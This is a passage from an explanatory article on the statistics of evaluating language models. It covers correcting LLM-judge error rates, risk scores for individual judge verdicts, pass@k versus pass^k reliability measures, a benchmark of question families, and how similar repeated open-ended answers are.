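In the example of the false improvement, an evaluator who corrects both scores with the first model's error rates gets 50% for the first model but (0.65 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 58% for the second. The correction increases the false gap from 5 points to 8 because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. With a J of 0.1, the same mistake in the error rates would have produced a false gap of 50 points.

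*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) warns about this with a real example. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro mathematics and biology questions, using two judges. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge's raw scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
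| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 or 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting each model separately avoided this confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of nearly three.

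Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, and checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a calibration. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence. The study compares only two small models, and the other subjects he tested gave more mixed results, so errors of 30 points may be rare. But checking the assumption requires human grades for every model, and sharing a calibration then saves much less human grading.

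### How far to trust a single verdict

Even a perfectly corrected average doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong. In the first example, 45 of the 60 accepted answers were correct, so an accepted answer has a 75% chance of being correct. As with proofs, a judge that is good enough to compare models may be too unreliable to grade single answers.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan tried to identify the doubtful verdicts without human grades. They gave each verdict by a panel of judges a risk score based on three signals. The first is how close the panel's average preference is to 50–50, and the second is how far each judge's confidence is from what the other judges' answers would predict. The third, available for three of the five benchmarks, is how much the preference changes when the evaluator swaps the order of the answers or, in two of those,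 rewords the instructions.

| Benchmark | Judges | Wrong majority verdicts | Wrong verdicts in the half with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

An evaluator could accept the safer half of the verdicts automatically and send the rest to people. But most of the benefit comes from simple measures of uncertainty. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 14.7% of the accepted verdicts were wrong with the new score, compared with 17.4% with a score based only on the panel's average probability.

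The new score's more distinctive advantage is that it can find errors on which the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose answer A although the human voter had chosen B. Measuring disagreement between the judges would have missed the problem, but the panel's preference was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers. One human vote is a weak standard, so some of the "errors" on Chatbot Arena are differences of taste. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because judges can share a bias.

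### Several attempts at the same question

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes three ways to summarise repeated attempts. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a task, each with a 70% chance of success.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
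|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts (pass@1) | How often does one attempt succeed? | 0.7 | 70% |
| pass@5 | How often does at least one of five succeed? | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 99.8% |
| pass^5 | How often do all five succeed? | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |

The choice between pass@5 and pass^5 depends on the use. If the model is writing proofs in Lean, a program can discard the failures and one success is enough, so pass@5 is appropriate. A company that wants to process invoices without supervision cares more about pass^5, which counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed.

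Pass^5 magnifies the effect of wrongly rejected answers, as all-must-pass rubrics do, while pass@5 magnifies the effect of wrongly accepted ones. If a judge has a specificity of 70% and makes independent errors, a model that never solves the task would still get a measured pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

An average of 70% over a whole benchmark doesn't determine pass@5 or pass^5. The model might solve every task 70% of the time, or it might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%. Real models fall between these extremes, as the results of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) show.

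| Model | One attempt | All eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 69% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 5% of them (0.69⁸). Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same average, but Gemini succeeds every time on some tasks, while Kimi does so on almost none.

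The same distinction determines whether more attempts make an average more precise. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a benchmark average over M tasks into

(τ² + σ²)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and σ² is the average variance from the limited number of attempts at each task. Only σ² shrinks when the model makes more attempts. With 100 tasks, a 70% average and one attempt each, the 95% margin is 9 points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to 3 points if all tasks are equally hard for the model, but don't reduce it at all if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others. In that case the evaluator needs more tasks. (This applies to estimates for tasks of the same kind in general. For the average on those 100 tasks alone, more attempts are enough.)

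### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied the stricter standard to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times. The main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, so one wrong answer among the 16 means the model fails that family.

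The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

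The middle column shows that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly varied between attempts. It nearly always failed the same few questions, and its score dropped mainly because a family contains four different questions. Averaged over all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Grading errors probably explain little of the drop. A second model reviewed the rejected answers and marked only 3% as possibly correct. Refusals mattered more for some models, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% without them.

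The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several models available in mid-2026 had got wrong. This made the test harder for models, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. There is also no human score for the main measure, because people answered only one question from each family. They got 90.8% right. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each of four questions would get all four right 68% of the time, which is less than the best models managed with 16 attempts.

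Mistakes in perceiving images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's main score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Kelly and colleagues say the main score measures a model's floor, whereas most benchmarks measure its ceiling.

### Variety in open-ended answers

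For creative requests, giving the same answer every time is a weakness. Suppose 50 people each ask for a metaphor about time. One model compares time to a river in all 50 answers, while another writes 50 different metaphors that are just as good. An evaluation that collects one answer per prompt would rate both models equally, as would voters comparing single answers.

To measure how similar a model's repeated answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They converted the answers to embeddings and calculated the average similarity between answers by the same model to the same prompt. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, although the settings allowed a lot of randomness. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

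Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. The 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Asking several models may therefore add less variety than an evaluator expects.

The similarity figures are hard to interpret on their own. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different prompts. Two metaphors about time will have similar embeddings partly because both are about time. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare the models with people answering the same prompts 50 times. The groups of metaphors and the phrases that recurred word for word are more direct evidence of repetition. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) examined 105 models and again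 treats convergence between them as a general finding. It collected eight answers for each prompt and reported how often a model agreed with other models separately from how often it agreed with itself.
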